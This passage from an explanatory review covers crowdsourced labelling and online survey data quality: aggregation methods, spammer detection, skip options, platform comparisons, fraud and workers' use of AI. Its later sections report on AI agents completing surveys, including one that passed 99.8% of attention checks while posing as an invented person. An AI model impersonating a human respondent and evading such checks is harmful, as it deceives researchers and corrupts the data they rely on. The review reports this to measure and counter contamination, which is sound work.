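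They also compared several ways of choosing labels. The table shows each method's F1 score, a version of the F-score averaged over the possible labels. GLAD is an older model that accounts for each question's difficulty, and MACE estimates how likely each worker is to answer in earnest rather than spam.

| Dataset (average answers per item) | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
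| Similar-looking animals (5) | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.823 |
| Music genres (4) | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (6) | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.916 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (10) | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.922 |
| Everyday images (51) | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Everyday images (3) | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.911 |

The gain was largest for music genres, where majority voting did worst. The more elaborate methods had almost nothing to correct on the images with 51 answers each. On the images with only three, Dawid and Skene's method did slightly but significantly worse than a majority vote. One likely reason is that, with ten labels, the method has to estimate 90 error rates for each worker, and the average worker gave only about 200 answers. Test-theory models had the best F1 score on four of the six datasets, though by small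 margins.

No single method performed best everywhere, so a requester with some gold questions should compare a few methods. Majority voting is a reasonable choice when the questions are easy and the workers are broadly similar in ability, but a poor one when a few workers are much better than the rest or many answers are random.

### Finding spammers in the answers

A spammer's answers don't depend on what the photograph shows. For yes-or-no questions, a simple spammer score is the share of owls the worker calls "owl" minus the share of other birds the worker calls "owl". The workers in the owl example score 0.62 − 0.04 = 0.58. Someone who tosses a coin scores zero, and so does someone who always answers "no", even though "no" is correct for 90% of the photographs. A worker who has misread the instructions and swaps the two answers gets a negative score, but those answers are still useful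 because the requester can reverse them.

Weighting methods discount spammers, unlike plain averages and votes. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) describes an experiment that added up to nine random ratings to each item in a set of search-engine results. The random ratings degraded the results of the mean, median and majority vote much more than those of models that estimated each rater's expertise. Wullschleger and colleagues replaced the labels of up to half of the workers on the animal dataset with random ones. Every method was robust to a few random workers, but majority voting fell further behind the others as the number of random workers rose.

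Deleting low-scoring workers is riskier. *Balancing Quality and Variation*, a 2025 paper, reports that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels. A person who sincerely finds a comment offensive when most others do not will agree with them less often, and may look like a spammer. Wullschleger and colleagues warn of the same bias against valid minority views. Disagreement over photographs of birds is mostly error, but a requester who asks for opinions may want to measure the disagreement.

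### Letting people choose their questions

Skipping affects both who answers and how well they answer, and an experiment on Mechanical Turk measured both effects. In *A Bayesian model of knowledge and metacognitive control* (2017), Bennett, Benjamin and Steyvers gave 83 workers 100 two-option general-knowledge questions in blocks of 20. In each block, 39 workers, assigned at random, chose which five questions to answer, while the other 44 answered five that the researchers picked at random. Every worker received a flat $1.

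Workers who chose their questions were right 86% of the time, against 67% for the others. This was partly because they chose easier questions, but they also did better on the same questions. Their combined answers were right on 79% of the 100 questions, against 73% for the other group, even though the seven questions that nobody chose were counted as wrong.

The same researchers, with Percy Mistry, published further results in 2018. On a harder set of questions, letting workers choose raised the accuracy of the majority answers from 46% to 58.5%. In another experiment, workers could answer as many of the easier questions as they liked, and answered 44 on average. Their majority answers were right on 82% of questions, compared with 78.5% for workers with assigned questions. Workers who had to choose exactly 25 reached only 76%. (These scores gave half a point for an unanswered question or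 a tie.)

All these comparisons gave weak evidence on majority answers, because 100 questions give few chances for a majority to change. The average share of right answers per question is a more sensitive measure. It rose from 67% to 79% with the easier questions in the first experiment, and from 69% to 76% when workers could choose as many as they liked. Workers seem to know fairly well which questions they can answer, even when nobody pays them for choosing well.

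Bennett and colleagues also tried keeping the answers of workers who chose their questions and adding one answer from the assigned group for each question that nobody had chosen to answer. This combined crowd performed well across the whole set of questions.

In later work, Bennett added six questions with no right answer to 94 ordinary ones. These six were in effect gold questions whose right answer was to skip. Crowds made up of people who left all six blank were smaller but more accurate. When people could skip, this test was a better predictor of how much they would contribute to the crowd than a direct measure of their accuracy.

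### Skips as evidence

A requester who ignores blanks can misjudge how much workers know. Bennett's two groups were randomly assigned from the same pool, so they should have had the same knowledge on average. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the workers who chose their questions knew much more.

Bennett and colleagues' model avoids this mistake by explaining workers' choices of questions and their answers together. In the model, each worker either believes they know the answer or does not, with a probability that depends on the worker's skill and the question's familiarity. Workers tend to choose questions they believe they know, and they are usually right more often on those, so passing over a question is evidence that the worker did not expect to know the answer. The model estimated almost the same average skill for both groups, as it should have. It predicted 79% accuracy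 for the workers who chose their questions and 67% for the others, which captured much of the gap but understated it.

A skip can also be evidence about the photograph. The simplest way to use it is to treat "skip" as one more possible answer in a worker's confusion matrix. If a worker skips 30% of owls and 10% of other birds, a skip triples the odds that the photograph shows an owl, raising a 10% probability to 25%. If the worker skips both equally often, a skip leaves the probability unchanged.

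Researchers developed payment rules that encourage skipping before they adapted methods more advanced than majority vote to handle skipped questions. This is partly why Shah and Zhou used majority vote to combine the answers when they found fewer errors with their skip-based rule.

Another approach corrects for how often each worker answers. Ueda and colleagues found that in two of the four datasets they examined, the workers who answered most tended to be less accurate, and some of them were right only about half the time on yes-or-no questions. These workers have the most influence on an ordinary vote. Ueda and colleagues therefore divided each vote by the estimated probability that the worker would answer that question, so a vote from a worker who answers one question in ten counts five times as much as a vote from one who answers half. With two answers per question, accuracy rose from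 77% to 81% on one of these two datasets and from 79% to 83% on the other. With eight answers per question, the correction raised accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

In simulations, the same correction made the labels worse when the workers who answered most were at least as accurate as the others. A payment rule that succeeds in making unsure workers skip will probably create this situation, because those who answer most will then tend to know most. The correction would give their answers less weight. Without some known answers, a requester cannot tell whether the workers who answer most are less accurate than the others.

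### When an "unsure" option saves money

Skipping improves the remaining answers but leaves fewer of them, and the requester may have to pay for the skips too. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, work out when allowing skips is worthwhile for yes-or-no questions decided by majority vote. They assume at first that an answer and an "unsure" cost the same, so the total cost depends only on how many workers see the question.

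Let *μ* be the workers' average accuracy. If everyone answers, the number needed for a reliable label grows roughly in proportion to

1 / (2*μ* − 1)².

If only workers with an accuracy of at least *T* answer, and they make up a share *η* of the crowd, it grows roughly in proportion to

1 / (*η*(2*T* − 1)²).

The unsure option therefore saves money when the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of answers. Suppose 20% of workers are right 90% of the time and the rest are right 52.5% of the time, which averages 60%. The first expression gives 25 and the second, with *T* at 90%, gives 7.8. An exact calculation gives a similar saving. A majority vote, again with ties settled at random, needs about 65 workers to be right 95% of the time if everyone answers, but only 18 if the weaker workers choose "unsure".

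Now suppose half the workers are right 65% of the time and half 55%. The average is still 60%, but the two expressions give 25 and 22, and the requester would save only about seven workers in 65. An "unsure" option is worth most when a few workers know far more than the others. Ding and Zhou's recommended threshold reflects this:

*T* = *μ* + ½√(1 − √(1 − 4*σ*²)),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of accuracy across workers. It rises as workers differ more. In the crowd with the 90% workers, *σ* is 15 percentage points and the recommended threshold is about 71%.

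Ding and Zhou first treat accuracy as if the requester could see it, but workers decide whether to answer based on their confidence, which may be wrong. Ding and Zhou assume that confidence and accuracy tend to rise together, and they suggest screening workers with one or a few gold questions before the task. For a requester who cannot estimate the spread of accuracy in advance, they propose trying several thresholds and gradually favouring the one with the highest product of (2*T* − 1)² and the share of workers who answer.

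If answering and clicking "unsure" pay the same, workers may click "unsure" every time. Ding and Zhou propose paying *T* for an "unsure", 1 for an answer that matches the combined label, and nothing for any other answer. This pays workers for agreement, so it has the weakness with rare answers described earlier.

Ding and Zhou tested the unsure option only on simulated workers, whose average accuracy was just 52%. The option reduced the number of workers needed for accurate labels in every crowd they tried, and the reduction was largest where accuracy varied most.

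## Measured quality of data from paid crowds

Payment rules and voting methods are of limited help if many workers never read the question. Researchers have measured how often this happens since the early years of Mechanical Turk, and early studies found it much less often than later ones did.

### Early results

In 2008, Snow and co-authors showed that combined labels from non-experts could match experts' labels on a range of language tasks. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), this finding led many researchers to build training data and benchmarks from crowd labels. However, the 2008 finding was about combined labels, and a vote can hide a lot of careless work by individual workers.

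Survey researchers usually need each person's own answer, so they cannot rely on a vote. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* reports that Berinsky, Huber and Lenz (2012) repeated tests of well-known biases in judgement and found the same biases among Mechanical Turk workers. The workers were varied, though they leaned liberal and included very few older adults.

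*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) describes another early study, in which workers answered personality questionnaires about as consistently as people tested in person, even when the pay was one cent. In 2014, Eyal Peer and co-authors reported that researchers who recruited only highly rated workers did not need attention checks. But Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* that a high rating was no longer enough.

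### The decline around 2018

Researchers began to worry about Mechanical Turk data in the summer of 2018. *An MTurk Crisis?* (Chmielewski and Kucker, 2020) compared personality data from several years. According to Douglas and colleagues' summary, quality had fallen since 2015, with more workers contradicting themselves, writing incoherent answers or reporting experiences that were impossible or very unlikely.

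Fraud was part of the cause. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, audited 38 studies for respondents who used remote servers to get into surveys that should have excluded them. The practice existed before 2018 but had become more common by then, and these respondents gave particularly poor answers. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018) traced some of the activity to Venezuela, where inflation was heading towards one million per cent and even a few US cents were worth earning. Its evidence came partly from posts on workers' forums, so it shows a motive for some of the fraud but not how much of it came from Venezuela.

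In *The micro-task market for lemons*, Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021) judged 25% to 35% of the data from three surveys between 2018 and 2020 to be of doubtful quality, and estimated that bad answers had shrunk one experimental effect by 28%. People who don't read a question can't react to changes in its wording, so if 28% of respondents don't read the question in a wording experiment, a true difference of 10 points between two groups appears as 7.2. To detect the smaller difference as reliably, a researcher needs about 1.9 times as many respondents (1/0.72²).

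Other estimates of bad data depend heavily on how it is defined. Webb and Tangney concluded that 97% of one Mechanical Turk sample was invalid. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Sulik, a critic, replied that they had used raw data without basic quality checks and that researchers should expect 5% to 10% junk, depending on the platform.

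### Comparisons between platforms

In September 2020, Peer and colleagues gave the same survey to about 500 Americans from each of five sources, with no quality filters. It contained two attention checks and asked people to summarise two sets of instructions in their own words. It also offered a small bonus for each number puzzle people said they had solved, and one puzzle had no solution.

| Source | Passed both attention checks | Understood both sets of instructions | Did not claim to solve the impossible puzzle |
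|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 68.7% | 81% | 84% |
| Mechanical Turk | 45.5% | 42% | 55% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 46.6% | 45% | 55% |
| Qualtrics panel | 22.5% | 52% | 78% |
| Dynata panel | 22.1% | 51% | 69% |

Three of the study's five researchers worked for Prolific. The study paid participants £1.50 on Prolific and $1.50 on Mechanical Turk, so Prolific's participants earned nearly 30% more. Researchers at CloudResearch objected that the study had left their company's quality filters off.

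Peer and colleagues ran a second study in March 2021, with more equal pay and the usual filters, which required an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 100 earlier submissions. For the CloudResearch sample, they also turned on the company's block on low-quality workers. On a combined score out of seven, Prolific averaged 5.87, CloudResearch 5.78 and Mechanical Turk 4.55. The difference between Prolific and CloudResearch was not statistically significant. This result is easier to trust because it favoured a competitor of the researchers' employer.

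Douglas and colleagues, who had no ties to any platform, reached a similar ranking with 2,729 people. They counted respondents as high quality if they met a set of standards that included passing attention checks, giving meaningful answers and working slowly enough to have read the questions. Each high-quality respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 on Qualtrics. Participants on the first three platforms received 96 cents each. Together with the platform fees that Douglas and colleagues quote, these figures imply that about two thirds of Prolific's respondents met the standards, compared with about a quarter on Mechanical Turk.

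These studies measure carelessness, misunderstanding and dishonesty. Almost nothing in them could leave an attentive person unsure, so they don't show how often workers guess when they have partial knowledge.

### Bleach drinkers and other false findings

In May 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveyed people online about their cleaning habits during the pandemic. Four per cent said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent infection, which would be about ten million people across the adult population. But AARP reported that the survey had 502 respondents, so the finding rested on about 20 people.

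Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey with 1,288 people, using the same questions and sample provider. They added tests of attention and basic English, and asked questions such as whether the respondent had ever suffered a fatal heart attack or ate concrete for its iron. In the second of their two samples, they also asked people who reported a dangerous practice whether they had meant to give that answer. Every report of swallowing or gargling a cleaning product came from a respondent they classed as problematic.

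Bad respondents could have produced the CDC's figure if 8% of the sample clicked at random, or if 4% always chose "yes". Litman and colleagues note that bad respondents in online panels tend to choose "yes".

The replication leaves open the possibility that some people drank bleach. Even if none of 1,000 careful respondents had done so, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, which is several hundred thousand adults. Several of the researchers worked for CloudResearch, which sells a screening tool built in the same way as their attention test. Calls to US poison centres about disinfectants provide some independent evidence, and they also make millions of bleach drinkers implausible. The calls rose from 25,021 in the first three months of 2019 to 28,158 in the same months of 2020, and half of them concerned children under five.

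Surveys drew unreliable answers before paid crowds existed. In a large American study of adolescents, 253 people reported using an artificial limb for more than a year, but interviewers who later met them could confirm only two of these reports. Papers based on the study claimed differences between groups that other researchers later found to be substantially overstated, and some of them were retracted.

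False answers can also make unrelated things look connected when some respondents habitually say "yes". Suppose nobody drank bleach, but 4% of respondents say "yes" to everything, and 10% of the others have had an upset stomach. Everyone who reports drinking bleach will then also report an upset stomach, compared with 10% of the other respondents. Random answers, by contrast, usually weaken real relationships.

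In a study by Kay (2025), *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, participants rated 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, and most pairs did correlate negatively among 100 people on Prolific and 100 on CloudResearch's Connect. In samples of 400 and 600 from Mechanical Turk, over 96% of the pairs correlated positively. Kay had earlier found a correlation of 0.54 between "I do not sleep well" and "I sleep soundly" in a sample of 562 workers.

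Careless respondents don't have to be a majority to reverse a correlation. Score answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree". Suppose attentive people score +1 on one statement and −1 on its opposite, with half of them each way round, and careless people score +2 on both. If *c* is the careless share, the covariance between the two statements is

(4*c* − 1)(1 − *c*),

which becomes positive once *c* passes 25%. At 40%, the correlation is +0.23.

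### AI-written summaries in 2023

ChatGPT gave workers a quick way to produce fluent text. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. In early June 2023, 44 workers wrote 48 summaries, of which 46 remained after duplicates were removed. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries of these abstracts from those people wrote before ChatGPT existed.

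The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written. With a stricter cut-off of 98% probability, it flagged 15 (33%). The published range of 33% to 46% comes from this choice of cut-off. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates together run from 20% to 61%. Records of workers' typing supported the classifier. All 15 summaries flagged at the strict cut-off involved pasted text, and all five summaries typed without pasting were classified as human-written.

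Veselovsky and colleagues chose a task that was laborious for people and easy for AI, and they warned that the result might not apply to other tasks. Later accounts have often left out this warning. Even Velutharambath and colleagues, writing for specialists, cite the study as an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers rely on language models to produce text. The study did not estimate the share for Mechanical Turk as a whole, or for workers who only had to click "owl" or "falcon".

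In a pilot study reported by Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted text. The researchers offered this figure as an illustration, but CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms* presented it as a sign that AI answers were swamping online questionnaires. People also copy and paste for other reasons, such as looking up a word, so 45% is at most an upper limit on the share who pasted AI answers.

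Better evidence comes from Prolific, where Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the summarising task to 168 people in July 2023. Their paper, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that AI wrote 33% to 35% of the summaries. Two of the researchers worked for Prolific, which had no obvious interest in a high figure.

The AI summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the summaries classed as human, but they were much more alike. The similarity may not matter to a requester who wants one good summary, but it is a problem for one who wants independent answers, because workers who use the same model may all submit the same mistake. Workers can also submit a model's answer for a hard photograph they would otherwise have skipped, so the requester doesn't learn that they were unsure.

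### AI use in 2025 and 2026

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in July and August 2025, accepting only people with approval rates above 98%. They flagged likely AI use from copy-and-paste patterns and respondents' own admissions. They flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents, but nobody on Prolific, also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

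The samples are small, but sampling error can't explain so large a gap. The 84% may include people who used no AI, because careless workers clicking at random could have reported using it, but either way the requester received few useful answers.

Xu and Malkin found no sign of AI agents, programs that complete a survey by themselves. An agent that Sean Westwood reported in November 2025 passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks and kept its answers consistent with an invented identity, according to the abstract in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). This result shows what an agent could do once it had reached a survey, but not how many agents were on the platforms.

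Two 2026 preprints measured how common automated respondents were, with very different results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as automated, and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged answers were so poor that they looked more like the output of older scripts than of modern AI. Differences in quality between human respondents on different types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or of people using AI for help.

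Prolific funded the study and built the detector. In trials, the detector correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. With only 124 human surveys tested, the false-alarm rate could still be about 2%, so the few detections on other platforms could all be mistakes. The greater worry is that the detector may miss agents unlike those in the trials. Westwood declined to join the project and objected that outsiders could not test the detector.

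*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests and may have sampled different platforms, so their results don't directly contradict. Both suggest that data quality depends heavily on the platform.

Much of the later argument is about what counts as contamination. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get help from AI, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that hold platform accounts without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only an agent that was given a link, and that an agent with its own account would also have to build a credible history. One of the researchers worked for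 Prolific and another had advised it. Their distinctions are sound, but a person with a verified account could hand each survey to an agent, which would need no history of its own.

Some early warnings about bots have not held up. Researchers who suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because of unusual response times later accepted that such patterns were not enough evidence of bots. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* still maintains their broader warning and demonstrates bots completing three typical experiments. In 2026, CloudResearch reported from its own monitoring that AI agents made up less than 0.1% of its respondents. The Prolific-funded study's lead author told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

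### Attention checks

Attention checks caught many careless workers on Mechanical Turk in 2020. Peer and colleagues measured how consistently workers answered a questionnaire about whether they enjoy thinking, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means the answers are unrelated. The 211 workers who passed both checks scored 0.94, and the 254 who failed at least one scored −0.12. Excluding those who failed therefore left consistent answers but removed more than half the sample.

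By the time of Kay's study, common attention checks no longer solved the problem. Answers to the opposite statements still correlated positively after screening. Workers may have learned to recognise the checks. In another study that Douglas and colleagues cite, about 15% of respondents gave incoherent answers, and about one in seven of those still passed the checks.

The checks also exclude some attentive people. In one study, some participants responded to the statement "All my friends are aliens" with thoughtful answers about life on other planets. Litman and colleagues used only questions that at least 95% of attentive people had answered as expected in trials. Even at a 95% pass rate, an attentive person who must pass three such questions has a 14% chance of failing at least one, if failures are independent.

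Respondents who use AI to answer surveys often fail attention checks, even though modern AI passes most of them. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, 67% of suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of other respondents. Three leading chatbots answered it correctly, so the suspected users had probably pasted AI text into the open-ended questions and clicked through the rest themselves. Screening on that question would have removed a third of the suspected AI users and 9% of everyone else.

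A good attention check has an obvious answer, so an honest worker who can't tell an owl from a falcon will still pass it. Such checks don't affect honest guessing unless workers learn from them to fear mistakes in general.

### Approval rates and vetted panels

The usual approval-rate filter failed in both recent tests on Mechanical Turk. Peer and colleagues required a 95% approval rate and still got poor data, and Xu and Malkin required more than 98% and flagged 84% of respondents. A likely reason is that academics are reluctant to reject work, as described earlier. The filter also excludes newcomers and careful workers whose work was unfairly rejected.

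Of the common filters, this one is most directly connected to honest guessing, because a rejected wrong label counts against the worker. It has no such effect in surveys of opinions and habits, where few answers can be shown to be wrong.

CloudResearch got much better data from Mechanical Turk workers when it vetted them. In Peer and colleagues' first study, which didn't use the company's filter, its sample was about as bad as the one recruited directly from Mechanical Turk. In the second study, which did, 69% of CloudResearch's respondents were honest about two impossible puzzles, compared with 46% of those recruited directly. Both groups had to have a 95% approval rate, so that requirement cannot explain the difference.

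Vetting did not stop many workers from lying about their eligibility. When offered a well-paid future study for an age group they did not belong to, 55% of the CloudResearch sample claimed to qualify, compared with 48% on Prolific and 60% on Mechanical Turk. Vetted workers also spent a median of eight hours a week on the site, compared with two on Prolific, so they were more likely to have seen common experiments before. None of these results shows whether vetted workers guess less when they are unsure, though workers selected for following instructions may be more likely to use a "don't know" button when told to.

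### Identity checks

Location and identity checks are aimed at duplicate accounts and people who lie about which country they are in. Kennedy and colleagues provided a tool for finding suspicious internet connections in existing data and a way to block them from new surveys. These blocks can also exclude honest people who use privacy software or share a connection with another participant.

CloudResearch's Connect requires workers to provide a government ID and a matching selfie. CloudResearch says that AI agents cannot complete this step without a stolen identity or somebody else's account. That is plausible, but the requirement also excludes people who have no suitable ID or don't want to give one to a survey company. According to its chief executive, Bradley, Prolific backs its bot checks with a promise to refund twice the cost of any response from an AI agent. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated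 Contamination in Online Research* notes that these measures have not been independently tested against determined cheats.

An identity check shows who opened the account, but not who or what wrote the answer. It doesn't stop a verified person from pasting in AI text or clicking at random, and it doesn't affect honest guessing.

### Asking people not to use AI, and catching those who do

Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use reduce AI use but don't end it. In July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 people on Prolific to nine versions of the summarising task. Estimated AI use was 28% with no restrictions and 16% when the instructions plainly asked people not to use AI and the text was an image that they couldn't copy. People who were directly asked not to use AI also included fewer of the essential keywords, even in summaries classed as human-written,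 so the request may have discouraged some harmless help.

On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste did little to improve answers. In Xu and Malkin's test, 29% of the 51 respondents gave irrelevant answers or a bare "yes" or "no" to open questions, and some seem to have bypassed the block. On Prolific, they only asked one group of 50 not to use AI, and flagged nobody in it, compared with four people in the group that wasn't asked. That difference could easily be chance.

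Relying on a detector of AI-written answers is risky when AI use is uncommon. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 8% of all answers are AI-written, 42% of the flagged answers are human. If 80% are AI-written, under 2% of the flagged answers are human. Rejecting flagged work could therefore be reasonable on a platform where AI use is common, but seriously unfair to workers where it is rare.

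Some researchers already reject submissions on weaker evidence. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowds and 44 had seen what they took to be AI use. Among those 44, 64% cited an AI-like writing style, 64% cited unusually fast work, and 39% had rejected submissions. Speed seems a poor clue, because the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of ten minutes over the survey, compared with six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

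### Higher pay

Douglas and colleagues cite a study of American and Indian workers on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay improved the data. In the proofreading experiments described earlier, more money could also produce more careful work. But Xu and Malkin paid the equivalent of $15 an hour for their surveys and still got the 84% result on Mechanical Turk. A higher fee rewards cheats as much as careful workers if the requester pays everyone, and it may attract more cheats.

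Unlike a filter, higher pay doesn't wrongly exclude any workers. If guessing and skipping earn the same fee, raising that fee gives workers no new reason to choose one over the other. An accuracy bonus already rewarded workers for looking answers up, and now it also gives them a reason to ask an AI model when they're unsure.

Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered an experiment, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, that should separate these effects. They plan to recruit about 3,000 people on Prolific and vary the base pay, the bonus, the technical obstacles to AI use and the penalty for using AI. The tasks include data labelling, probability questions and writing. The trial is due to end on 31 December 2026.
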